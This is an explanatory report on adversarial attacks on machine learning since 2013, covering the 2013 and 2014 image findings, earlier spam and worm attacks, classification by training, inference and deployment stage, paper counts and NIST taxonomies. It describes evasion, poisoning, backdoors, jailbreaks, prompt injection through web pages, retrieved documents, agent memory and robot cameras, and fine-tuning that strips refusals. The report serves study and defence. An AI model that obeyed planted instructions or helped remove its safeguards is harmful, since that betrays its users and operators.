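# The growth of adversarial attacks on machine learning since 2013, by stage: training, inference and deployment

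## What an adversarial attack is, and what was discovered in 2013

An adversarial attack on machine learning is a deliberate attempt to make a learned model err, leak information or serve the attacker by exploiting how the model learns or processes its inputs. For instance, a spammer might pad a message with harmless words until it gets past a filter. Other attackers might insert doctored examples into a model's training data, or send thousands of queries to a commercial model to build a copy of it. The term does not cover ordinary hacking, such as stealing the password to the server that runs the model.

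By December 2013, people had been attacking machine-learning models and publishing papers about it for about ten years. That month, researchers at Google, New York University and elsewhere reported that changes almost too small to see could make a neural network misclassify a photograph. Many accounts date the whole subject from this report, but it marks the start only of attacks on deep neural networks.

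### A model and how it learns

GoogLeNet is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It receives a photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The model is a function that turns this list into 1,000 probabilities, one for each category it can name, including "panda" and "gibbon". It calculates them by combining the list with several million adjustable numbers, called parameters, in successive layers of simple arithmetic. A network with many such layers is called "deep".

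A computer sets the parameters automatically, in a process called training. Developers first collect photographs with the correct labels attached (the training data) and choose a loss, a formula that scores how wrong an answer is. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If the model assigns "panda" a probability of 57.7% for a photograph of a panda, the loss is 0.55; at 100%, it would be zero. The computer then searches for parameters that make the loss small across all the training data. At each step, it calculates the gradient, a list of slopes, one per parameter, that measure how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It moves every parameter a little in the direction opposite to its slope, then repeats the process many times.

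An attacker can apply the same calculation to the picture by holding the parameters fixed and computing how the loss changes with each of the 150,528 input numbers. The result shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the model's answer worse as fast as possible.

Training also relies on the assumption that the model's later inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) call this assumption stationarity in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Low training loss is a reason to trust the model only to the extent that the assumption holds, and an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that violate it.

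### What attackers want and what they know

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference taxonomy of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks on predictive models by what the attacker damages. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the output that the attacker wants, such as "legitimate" for a piece of spam. An attack on availability spoils the service for everyone else, for instance by causing so many errors that the owner switches the filter off. An attack on privacy draws out information about the training data or about the model itself. (Computer security in general would call this last one confidentiality, but this field says "privacy" for both.)

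*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, distinguishes attackers who need one particular wrong answer from those who will accept any wrong answer. It is harder to make a model classify a photograph of a bus as an ostrich than to make it classify the photograph as anything except a bus.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the training data, the model's design and its parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because it gives a worst-case estimate of the damage. In a grey-box attack, they know part of this, perhaps the type of model and the features it uses but not the parameters. They can then gather similar data, train a substitute model (a "surrogate") and design the attack against that. In a black-box attack, they can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs.

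Biggio and Roli seem right that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system, although Vassilev and colleagues allow that one may know nothing. Anyone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its training data were pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. Attackers who lack even that much knowledge fail. If a malware detector classifies programs by what they do when they run, inserting code that never runs won't change its output.

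### The ostrich and the panda

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper about what deep networks had learned rather than about security. One of their methods was to search for the smallest change to an image that would change the label a network gave it. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team expected the search to alter something meaningful, such as the background or the shape of the object.

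Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that the classifier f gives f(x + r) = l, while every pixel stays within its legal range. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimised a weighted sum, c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), which penalises both the size of the change and the failure to reach the wrong label. They adjusted the weight c until the classifier gave the altered image that label.

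The search succeeded for every image the team tried, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. The paper shows altered photographs of different things, all of which AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The team named such inputs "adversarial examples".

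Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. Small changes that fool a classifier are therefore so rare that random testing would almost never find one, but an optimiser finds them easily.

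The other comparison tested transfer, which is whether images built to fool one network also fool another. Digits altered to defeat one small network made a second network, of a different size, err on 20.3% of them. Random noise larger than these alterations caused the second network no errors. Digits altered to defeat the second network made the first err on only 6.6%, so the paper's phrase "a relatively large fraction" includes some quite modest rates. Still, any transfer was unexpected, because the natural guess had been that each network's weak spots would be accidents of its own training run.

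In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (December 2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and moved every number in it up or down by 0.007, according to the sign of the gradient. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The loss described above, measured for the label "panda", rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96. The 0.007 is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input number. It corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the two pictures look the same to a human. The method pushes the image away from the correct label without choosing which wrong label replaces it.

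The panda example is sometimes wrongly dated to 2013, and it is easy to see why. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a mathematical paper from 2026, explains adversarial examples with a panda and, in the next paragraph, credits the 2013 team with first observing the phenomenon. Both statements are fair, but a hurried reader can easily conclude that the panda came from the 2013 team too. Surveys of the field, including *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), attribute the panda misclassified as a gibbon to the correct paper.

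In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a faster attack and proposed an explanation for adversarial examples. Their "fast gradient sign method" needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas the 2013 search needed a long optimisation. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, it caused one simple classifier to misclassify 99.9% of test digits. A stronger network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes that all push the same way add up to a large one. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

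### Ten years of earlier attacks

Spam filters were the first targets, because spammers tried to evade them from the day they went into service. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The standard filter of the time, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer then looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the total back under the threshold.

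Dalvi and colleagues tried this on a collection with 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of them when they were unmodified, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each. A filter redesigned to expect that trick missed only 93. That result depends on each side knowing the other's costs and methods, which the researchers thought unlikely in practice. The attack would now be called white-box, because the spammer knew how the filter worked.

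A year later Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied what a spammer could do without perfect knowledge of the filter. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) they trained two kinds of filter on mail that Hotmail users had labelled, and measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker with no access to the filter, working only from public word lists, needed 150 words or fewer, while one who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed 30. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be caught, because so much spam already contained them. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, they called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and gave efficient black-box methods for learning enough about a linear filter from its answers to defeat it.

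All of these attacks change the input to the trained filter, not the filter itself. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified such attacks as "exploratory", in contrast to "causative" attacks, which tamper with the training data. They also distinguished attacks on integrity from attacks on availability, and targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones. NIST's taxonomy still uses much of this vocabulary. Barreno and colleagues also suggested defences, which they acknowledged were speculative.

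Causative attacks, which most researchers now call poisoning, were already appearing. Vassilev and colleagues record the first known one in 2006, against software that writes detection signatures for computer worms. Such software collects suspicious network traffic and looks for patterns that the samples share. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, fed it fake suspicious traffic containing fake shared patterns, and the resulting signatures no longer described the worm. This attack may not have been the first. In February 2006, an article in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, was already discussing data from a poisoned spam filter that had begun marking too much good mail as spam. Vassilev and colleagues date the best-known attack of that kind to 2008. The attacker sends spam containing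 long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter trains on it as spam and starts blocking legitimate mail that contains those words.

By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers, which add up weights, were easy to evade. Some hoped nonlinear ones would be harder to evade. Early in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and found that the most aggressive evasion they could devise worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinear transformation hid the useful features from an attacker.

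Battista Biggio and colleagues at the University of Cagliari read this and realised that the gradient would reveal those features. The two teams worked together and published a conference paper, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues), later in 2013 but before the Google paper. They put it online in 2017. Their attack uses the classifier's internal score g(x), which is positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". They start with a malicious sample and follow the gradient downhill to make g as low as possible while staying within a fixed distance of the starting point. The descent can get stuck in regions where the classifier saw no training data and its score means little, so they add a second term that pulls the sample towards places where real legitimate samples cluster.

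The method worked on neural networks and on the nonlinear detectors that had seemed robust. It also worked in a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the type of classifier but has to train a surrogate on similar data. The earlier figure of 0.025% reflected a weak attack, so it didn't show how strong the detector was.

### Why the deep-network result drew more attention

According to NIST, the two 2013 teams discovered gradient-based attacks independently. Biggio and Roli complain that work on deep networks has since rediscovered much that was already known. Both worked on the Cagliari paper, so they have an interest in the claim, but the dates support it. The earlier work has not been forgotten, however. Carlini (2018), a prominent designer of attacks, lists the Cagliari paper among the first things newcomers should read.

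Still, the ostrich and panda examples became known far beyond computer security, while the PDF files did not. Part of the reason is that deep networks had just become the best available method for recognising images and speech, and engineers were planning to put them in cars and robots, so people outside security had cause to worry. Spam filters were an old product, and the people attacking them were already familiar.

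The larger part of the reason is probably that people could not see what had changed in the altered photographs. A spam message with 30 extra words has visibly changed, and it is unsurprising that this affects a filter that counts words. The result was a puzzle about learning as well as a security problem, because a system that had really learned what a panda looks like should still recognize one after changes about as small as the image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural images but a façade elsewhere. Transfer made the failure harder to explain, since networks with different designs and different training data shared some of the same errors.

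Because these pictures became famous, many researchers came to treat invisibility as part of the definition of an attack, and measured attacks by how little they changed the input. Biggio and Roli consider this the field's main misconception about evasion. Finding the smallest change that works is a good way to test how unstable a network is, but it leaves the sample only just across the decision boundary, where a slight adjustment of the threshold would catch it. Someone trying to get malware past a detector wants it to misclassify the file with high confidence, and will change the file as much as possible while keeping it working. Biggio and Roli would therefore test a model against increasingly large changes and plot how its accuracy falls.

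## Sorting attacks by the stage at which they strike

Surveys sort attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur, because some attacks can't be measured by how much they change an input. In 2006, Perdisci and colleagues corrupted what worm-detection software learned by feeding it fake traffic. Someone who copies a commercial model through its answers may send it only ordinary queries. The surveys disagree on how many stages there are, and they use "deployment" in at least three senses.

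### Three stages

In the training stage, a computer sets a model's parameters from data. This stage includes fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. Attacks at this stage include data poisoning and planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

At the inference stage, a trained model turns an input into an output. Its parameters stay fixed, and the attacker acts only through the input. In evasion, the attacker feeds the model adversarial examples. Jailbreaks and prompt injection also occur at this stage and target language models. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or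 an email, and the model follows them instead of those from its user or developer.

The deployment stage covers the model as a running service, including its interface, updates, software components and connected tools. Attackers at this stage may copy the model using its answers (model extraction) or find out whether a given record was in its training data (membership inference). They may also tamper with the files and software the service depends on.

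These stages can overlap. Inference happens during deployment, and a company may keep training a model it already sells.

### How the published schemes differ

Many surveys use only two stages. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) divides what attackers can do between a training phase and a testing phase. Vassilev and colleagues divide the life of a predictive model into training and deployment, and define deployment as the stage in which the model makes predictions on new data. Their NIST taxonomy therefore counts evasion as a deployment attack, alongside extraction and membership inference. For generative models, which produce text or images, they keep the two stages but label the later attacks "inference-time" instead of "deployment-time". The boundary between their two stages is fairly clear, but the later stage covers attacks as different as altering a photograph, stealing a model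 and hijacking an email assistant.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, divide attacks after training into two stages. Inference-time attacks use crafted queries to change a prediction or extract information, while deployment-time attacks target updates, configurations and the points where a model connects to other systems. But they make little use of this distinction in their table of ten kinds of attack. They mark five as possible at deployment (jailbreaks, model extraction, membership inference and two ways of recovering training data), and mark all five as possible at inference too. No row covers attacks on updates or configurations, although their definition of deployment-time attacks includes both.

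Other schemes use the same terms differently. In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), the typical deployment attack is a "weight attack", which alters the stored parameters of a finished model. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a five-phase scheme, taken from Wu and colleagues, that puts changes to the parameters in an earlier "post-training" phase and reserves "deployment" for attacks on a model already installed on a server or phone. In that scheme, "pre-training" means the time before training begins, when developers collect data, but Vassilev and colleagues, like most people who work on language models, use it for the first and largest part of training itself.

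*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives the most detailed division, with eight stages: data collection, pre-training, alignment (later training that teaches a model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests), packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool use, and deployment with maintenance. The survey treats these stages as security boundaries as well as periods, because an assistant can search a database, write a reply and operate a tool within a few seconds.

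The extra detail helps distinguish kinds of poisoning. An attacker can poison training data, a searchable database, a saved memory or the description of a tool, and each needs a different defence. However, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang discuss membership inference under pre-training, even though the attacker only queries the finished model, apparently because the weakness arises during pre-training, when the model memorises its data. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by when the attacker acts.

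Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, survey attacks on brain-computer interfaces, which translate brain signals into speech or commands. They divide the attacks into training-time attacks, inference-time attacks, extraction, and "pipeline" attacks on the systems that store, update and retrain models. They say they group these by life-cycle phase, but extraction is an attacker's goal rather than a phase.

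From here on, evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection count as inference attacks, while model extraction, privacy attacks and tampered components count as deployment attacks. The division is partly a convention, since evaders and extractors both send inputs and read outputs. But an evader needs the model to give a wrong answer, whereas an extractor can learn from correct ones, usually over a great many queries that the operator could notice or limit.

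This report also classifies tampered components differently from NIST. Vassilev and colleagues treat a poisoned model from a supplier as a training attack, because someone has interfered with its parameters or code. This report counts it under deployment, with the other files that an operator takes on trust and can check before installing. Poisoning data that the victim then trains on still counts as a training attack.

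| Attack | Vassilev and colleagues | Wang and Luan | Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Stage used from here on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Training | Training | Several, depending on the target | Training |
| Evasion | Deployment | Inference | Prompting and inference | Inference |
| Jailbreak | Deployment | Inference and deployment | Prompting and inference | Inference |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Inference and deployment | Pre-training | Deployment |
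| Membership inference | Deployment | Inference and deployment | Pre-training | Deployment |
| Tampered model from a supplier | Training | Not listed | Packaging and supply chain | Deployment |

### Hard cases

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants the behaviour during training, and the harm appears at inference, when someone presents the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, and Bagley and colleagues join the two steps with a dashed line in their diagram of attack types. But the attacker need not be the one who presents the trigger, since an innocent user may type it if it is an ordinary word.

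Backdoors count as training attacks because the trigger has no special effect on a model without the backdoor. The people who assemble the training data have the best chance of stopping a backdoor, since the finished model may pass every accuracy test. An operator can still screen inputs for triggers if somebody knows what to look for.

Many assistants search a collection of documents before answering and add the passages they find to the model's input, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can plant a document in that collection while the service is running, perhaps months before a user's question brings it up and the harm appears. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" but classify it as prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish documents written to turn up for particular questions from documents that contain instructions, since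 a planted falsehood can do damage without containing instructions.

Either way, the model's parameters do not change, and the document affects the model only when it is included in an input, so this is an inference attack. Whoever runs the database can restrict its sources, label where each passage came from and prevent the system from treating retrieved text as permission to act. The model's developer is often a different company and may never see the database.

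Attacks on an agent's saved memory are the hardest to assign to one of the three stages. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, carries them out with tools such as a web browser, and returns the results to the model. Some agents also save notes between sessions. If a malicious web page causes an agent to save a false note on Monday, the agent may act on it on Thursday. The lasting effect resembles poisoning, but the model's parameters do not change, and the operator can remove the note without retraining. The operator can also keep users' memories separate, so that a note saved in one person's session cannot affect another's. The attack is an inference attack under the definitions above, though they do not account well for lasting changes outside the parameters.

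Fine-tuning services raise a different problem, because training takes place during deployment. A customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version of its model on them. An attacker supplies harmful examples, either as the customer or by slipping them into an innocent customer's data. A common aim is to remove the model's refusals. The harm appears when somebody uses the new version. Wang and Luan count harmful fine-tuning as a training-time attack, which is right if an attack's stage depends on what is happening to the model's parameters.

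The company can inspect the uploads and repeat its safety tests on the fine-tuned model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend such tests after any fine-tuning, since even well-meant examples can weaken refusals. But if the developer has published the parameters, attackers can do the fine-tuning on their own computers, where nobody can check it. Vassilev and colleagues also cite an attack that used fine-tuning to extract personal information from a model's original training data. That attack works through training, but the filing rule places it, slightly awkwardly, under deployment with the other privacy attacks.

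Some models keep training after they are deployed. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself in real time from its conversations, and within a day its users had corrupted it so badly that Microsoft took it down. Such a model uses messages both as inputs to answer and as training data, so an attacker can corrupt its training during deployment. The harm appears after an update, and the operator could prevent it by controlling which messages the model learns from. This is data poisoning, and therefore a training attack, even though the model is already in public use.

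Operators cannot always switch off the updates. The software in a brain-computer interface needs regular recalibration because a user's brain signals change with medication, illness and time of day. Bagley and colleagues warn that operators could mistake slow, deliberate corruption for this natural drift. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in software that monitors industrial plants for attacks. This software often retrains on data from the running plant, so an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors until the software classifies them as normal and fails to detect a later attack.

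### Goals and access

Knowing an attack's stage mainly helps a defender work out what needs repair and who can repair it. Wang and Luan's main scheme groups jailbreaks with poisoning, because in both cases the attacker uses data to change what a model does. But the two are very different for a defender, because a jailbreak typically affects one conversation, while a poisoned model can affect everyone who uses it until somebody retrains or replaces it.

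The attacker's goal is much harder to infer from the stage. The fake traffic of 2006 and backdoors both strike at training, but the fake traffic attacked availability by making the worm signatures useless, while a backdoor usually attacks integrity. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a goal that was not needed for predictive models. They call it misuse, meaning that the attacker wants output the owner has restricted. A jailbroken model may be giving its user exactly what the user asked for, so it makes little sense to call the user the victim.

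The attacker's access also matters. A jailbreaker uses the model directly, so the operator can close the account. Someone who hides instructions in a web page may have no account, and the victim is often the user. Both attacks occur at inference and differ only in the attacker's access. Conversely, black-box evasion and model extraction can both succeed with query access alone, but this report classes them under different stages.

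Attackers can also combine stages. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning made a model leak more about which records it had trained on, and in which an extracted copy of a model helped attackers prepare adversarial examples. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sketch an attacker who begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it, and uses the agent's behaviour to gain further access. Anyone counting attacks by stage has to decide whether to count such a sequence as one attack or several.

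## How fast attack research has grown

Papers are easier to count than attacks, so people usually measure the growth of this field by the number of papers on arXiv, a free online archive where computer scientists post them, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. The number has risen steeply since 2013, but it is much less clear how fast it is rising now. The big counts also include papers on defences.

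### Carlini's list and its successor

Carlini kept an unfiltered list of papers about adversarial examples, and put its length at "1000+" in late 2019. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, and a research group at Waseda University in Tokyo has continued it since then. *New pages*, the group's announcement, describes a program that collects new papers from arXiv every week and a classifier that decides which of them belong. The group added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, which is eight a day, or about 244 a month. It added 226 in August 2026, slightly below the average.

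Like early spam filters, the classifier scores a paper by its words, giving most weight to words that are frequent in that paper and rare in others. The group trained it on the 13,697 older entries, and any new paper that scores 40% or more goes on the list. In a test on papers kept out of training, its AUC was 0.998, which means it scored a paper that belonged on the list higher than one that didn't 99.8% of the time.

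That is an excellent result, but it measures how well the classifier ranks papers, which is weak evidence of how many of those scoring above 40% really belong. Papers on other subjects vastly outnumber papers on adversarial examples, so even a tiny error rate can let in many unrelated papers. If the classifier wrongly let in one unrelated paper in a thousand, a month with 20,000 unrelated papers would add 20 entries, nearly a tenth of August's total. One of August's entries, *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection*, scored 73%. Judging by its title, the paper uses a model to detect SQL injection, an old way of breaking into databases through web forms, and does not involve attacks on the model itself.

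The classifier probably misses papers too, particularly on new subjects. Papers on images dominate the top of August's list, with scores above 90%. *TrustShiftProbe*, on attacks through the servers that connect agents to tools, scored 60%, and *HarnessRisk*, a safety benchmark for the software around agents, scored 56%. The training entries end in 2025 and contain none of the vocabulary that arrived afterwards, so some papers on the newest attacks presumably score below 40%.

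### NIST's searches

Vassilev and colleagues searched arXiv while preparing the 2023 edition of their NIST taxonomy, which came out in January 2024. They found more than 5,000 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 and 2022, and gave this as their reason for not attempting an exhaustive survey. In the 2025 edition, they put the total from 2021 to July 2024 at more than 11,354, which leaves about 6,350 papers for the nineteen months from January 2023.

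| Count | Period | Papers | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini's list | December 2013 to November 2019 | 1,000 or more | about 14 |
| Carlini's list | November 2019 to September 2025 | about 12,700 | about 180 |
| Waseda University's continuation | September 2025 to September 2026 | 2,806 | about 244 |
| Vassilev and colleagues' search | 2021 and 2022 | more than 5,000 | about 210 |
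| Vassilev and colleagues' search, by subtraction | January 2023 to July 2024 | about 6,350 | about 330 |

The monthly averages are rough. The first row is calculated on the assumption that the list begins with Szegedy's ostrich paper of December 2013. Since "1000+" is a minimum, the first average is probably too low and the second too high. The last row depends on NIST having run the same search both times, but neither edition gives its search terms alongside the count.

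Even so, it seems fairly safe to conclude that researchers produced far more of these papers per month after 2019 than before, because no plausible correction to the first two rows would eliminate the difference. NIST's searches also suggest that output kept rising in 2023 and early 2024, to roughly 60% above the rate of the previous two years.

Reading the first three rows as a steady climb from 14 to 180 to 244 is much less safe, because the middle figure is an average over nearly six years, during which the rate was presumably rising. If Carlini's list was growing by 50 papers a month at the end of 2019 and that rate then rose steadily, it must have reached about 310 a month when the list stopped at 13,697 papers. The continuation's 244 would then be a drop of more than a fifth. The totals are consistent with a slowdown in research on adversarial examples, a levelling off before 2025,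 or a classifier stricter than Carlini was.

NIST's figures are not directly comparable with the lists because they count different things. NIST's "adversarial machine learning" includes poisoning and privacy attacks, whereas Carlini treats adversarial examples as one sub-field, evasion, although the August 2026 entries also include papers on backdoors, model extraction, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The difference between NIST's 330 a month for 2023–24 and the continuation's 244 for 2025–26 therefore does not show that the field shrank by a quarter.

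### Attacks, defences and everything else

Not every paper on the list contains an attack. Of the ten August papers that the Waseda University classifier scored at 99% or higher, only two have titles that mention just an attack. Others on the list are benchmarks or pure theory, such as *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* surveys ways to use attack techniques to protect pictures from misuse.

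The counts also aren't adjusted for the growth of machine learning as a whole. The field has grown enormously since 2013, so papers on attacks would have multiplied even if researchers had become no more interested in them. To see whether interest grew, one would divide the counts by the number of machine learning papers in each year, but neither the two lists nor NIST's searches include that total.

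Between the table's first two rows, the monthly average rises as much as thirteenfold. If the output of machine learning research as a whole also rose thirteenfold between those periods, attacks and defences kept the same share of it. The increase in NIST's searches is far smaller, about 1.6 times, and the field's general growth could account for a good part of it. The recent increase is therefore weak evidence of any special interest in attacks, though the earlier one is harder to explain by general growth.

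All of these figures omit papers that were never posted to arXiv, and a single paper may describe several attacks or apply an old one to a new product.

### A branch that stopped growing

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, counted more strictly and found that research on attacks against models trained on tabular data had stopped growing. Tabular data are records in rows and columns, such as loan applications or network traffic logs. They included only papers that introduced a new attack on such models, and excluded papers that mainly proposed defences or reused known attacks.

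A search of four databases in February and March 2025 found 853 papers after duplicates were removed, but only 22 qualified. Following citations from those 22 and checking the first 100 Google Scholar results added 31 more, for a total of 53. These had appeared in 46 venues, so a count that covered only the leading conferences would have missed most of them.

The yearly number of papers rose from 2018 to a peak in 2021, then levelled off through 2024. The most-cited papers all date from 2018 to 2021. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that researchers shifted their attention to generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators.

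The 53 papers are spread over seven years, so two or three more in 2023 would change the pattern. The Google Scholar search may also have favoured older papers, which have had more time to collect citations. But the explanation is believable, and it suggests that paper counts follow researchers' interests more closely than they follow actual use. Hospitals, banks and security companies have continued to rely on tabular models since 2021, and in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that predictive systems still made up most industrial applications of AI.

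Keyword searches can return mostly irrelevant papers. Fewer than 3% of the 853 search results contained what the team was looking for. NIST searched for something much broader, so the same percentage wouldn't apply to its 11,354 references, but the number of new attacks among them must be considerably smaller than the number of papers.

### Counting kinds of attack

NIST's series of taxonomies is probably the best record of the variety of attacks, because the same institution has now tried to name the main kinds four times. Paper counts don't measure variety, since many papers could describe the same attack.

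NIST's first attempt at a taxonomy was *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft from October 2019. Its keywords name three kinds of attack: evasion, poisoning and "oracle", an older term for learning about a model by querying it. NIST never issued a final version, and in March 2023 replaced it with a draft of the current series. Comparing the three keywords with the longer lists in later editions doesn't measure growth, because each keyword covers a family of attacks. Model extraction and membership inference, for example, are both oracle attacks.

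NIST's 2023 and 2025 editions each have a diagram of attack classes for predictive models, and both diagrams contain the same 13 names. The classes include evasion, several types of poisoning, and energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs that make a model waste power or time. By NIST's classification, the variety of attacks on predictive models did not grow between the two editions, although thousands of papers appeared in that period.

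The changes were in the part on generative models, which NIST said it had restructured to reflect recent developments in the technology and how businesses were using it. The 2025 edition also introduced an index that gives each kind of attack a code. Vassilev and colleagues list 15 distinct codes for predictive models and 13 for generative ones. Five codes, including those for data poisoning and membership inference, are in both lists, so the index has 23 distinct codes. The eight codes used only for generative models cover attacks such as prompt injection, prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal instructions its developer meant to keep hidden) and "compromising connected resources".

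The total of 23 depends heavily on how NIST assigned the codes. Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the parameters directly, has three codes, for attacks on availability, attacks on integrity and tampering by a supplier. Prompt injection has one code, although the index lists it under four goals. If NIST had treated it like model poisoning, it would have four codes. Counting every line of the index gives 36 attacks, while counting distinct names gives 21.

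In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of Vassilev and colleagues' index, which it intends to correct in a future revision. That page lists all the codes for predictive models and the first few for generative ones, so the exact totals may change slightly.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft, open for public comment until 18 December. It concentrates on attacks on agents and gives them a separate index alongside the general one. A year and a half earlier, agents had a short section near the end of the part on generative models. This expansion is the clearest sign in the series that the targets have changed.

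The draft also calls AI "super intelligence", or "SI". In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make this substitution (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which is not the taxonomy's subject. In the draft's abstract, Vassilev and colleagues repeat the 2025 abstract almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

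### Whether a new name means a new attack

Anyone searching for papers by attack name would get different totals from year to year without any change in what attackers do, because the names often change. The 2023 edition of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy used the term "direct prompt injection", which became "direct prompting" in the 2025 edition. The 2023 edition also listed evasion among the main attacks on generative models. The 2025 edition dropped it from that list, although people were still giving such models adversarial inputs. "Misuse" replaced "abuse", and the meaning seems to have changed too. The earlier edition discussed abuse under instructions planted in text that a model reads, while the later edition's index lists misuse under ordinary prompt injection, its term for a user's own attempts to get around a model's restrictions.

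Researchers also add new names when they adapt an attack to a different type of data. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted 61 attacks in the 53 papers on tabular data, and many of the gradient-based ones are adapted from attacks on images. C-IFGSM, from 2020, repeatedly applies the fast gradient sign method from the panda paper and at each step blocks changes that would break the relations between columns. This matters because an automatic check would flag a loan application whose total debt did not equal the sum of its debts. C-IFGSM is still an evasion attack, however, and Vassilev and colleagues say that their classification does not depend on the type of data, so all 61 attacks would fit under two of their codes, evasion and black-box evasion.

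Both ways of counting are valid. A bank that wants to test its fraud detector needs the finer count of 61, because it would learn very little from an attack that produces impossible records. The coarser count is better for judging whether attackers have found new ways to exploit machine learning. It is reasonable to treat a newly named attack as an old one under another name if the two match on all five points that NIST uses: the type of system, the stage, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can do, and what the attacker knows.

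Prompt injection was new by that test. It requires neither a gradient nor access to the training data, and it has no equivalent in attacks on spam filters or image classifiers, because they don't follow instructions. Many of the attacks on agents are harder to classify. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, another of the August 2026 entries on the Waseda University list, studies written instructions that a robot reads through its camera. The mechanism is prompt injection, with paper in place of a web page. But the attacker has to be able to put something in front of the robot, and the resulting failure is a physical movement, which gives a practical reason to list it separately.

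## Evasion: inputs altered to make a trained model err

In evasion, the attacker starts with an input x, such as a photograph, whose correct label is y, and looks for a change δ that makes the model's loss on x + δ as large as possible. Some limit on δ is necessary, because otherwise the attacker could just replace a photograph of a bus with one of an ostrich. Researchers therefore write the attack as an optimisation problem:

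maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ of size at most ε.

Here L is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, which stay fixed, and ε is the perturbation budget.

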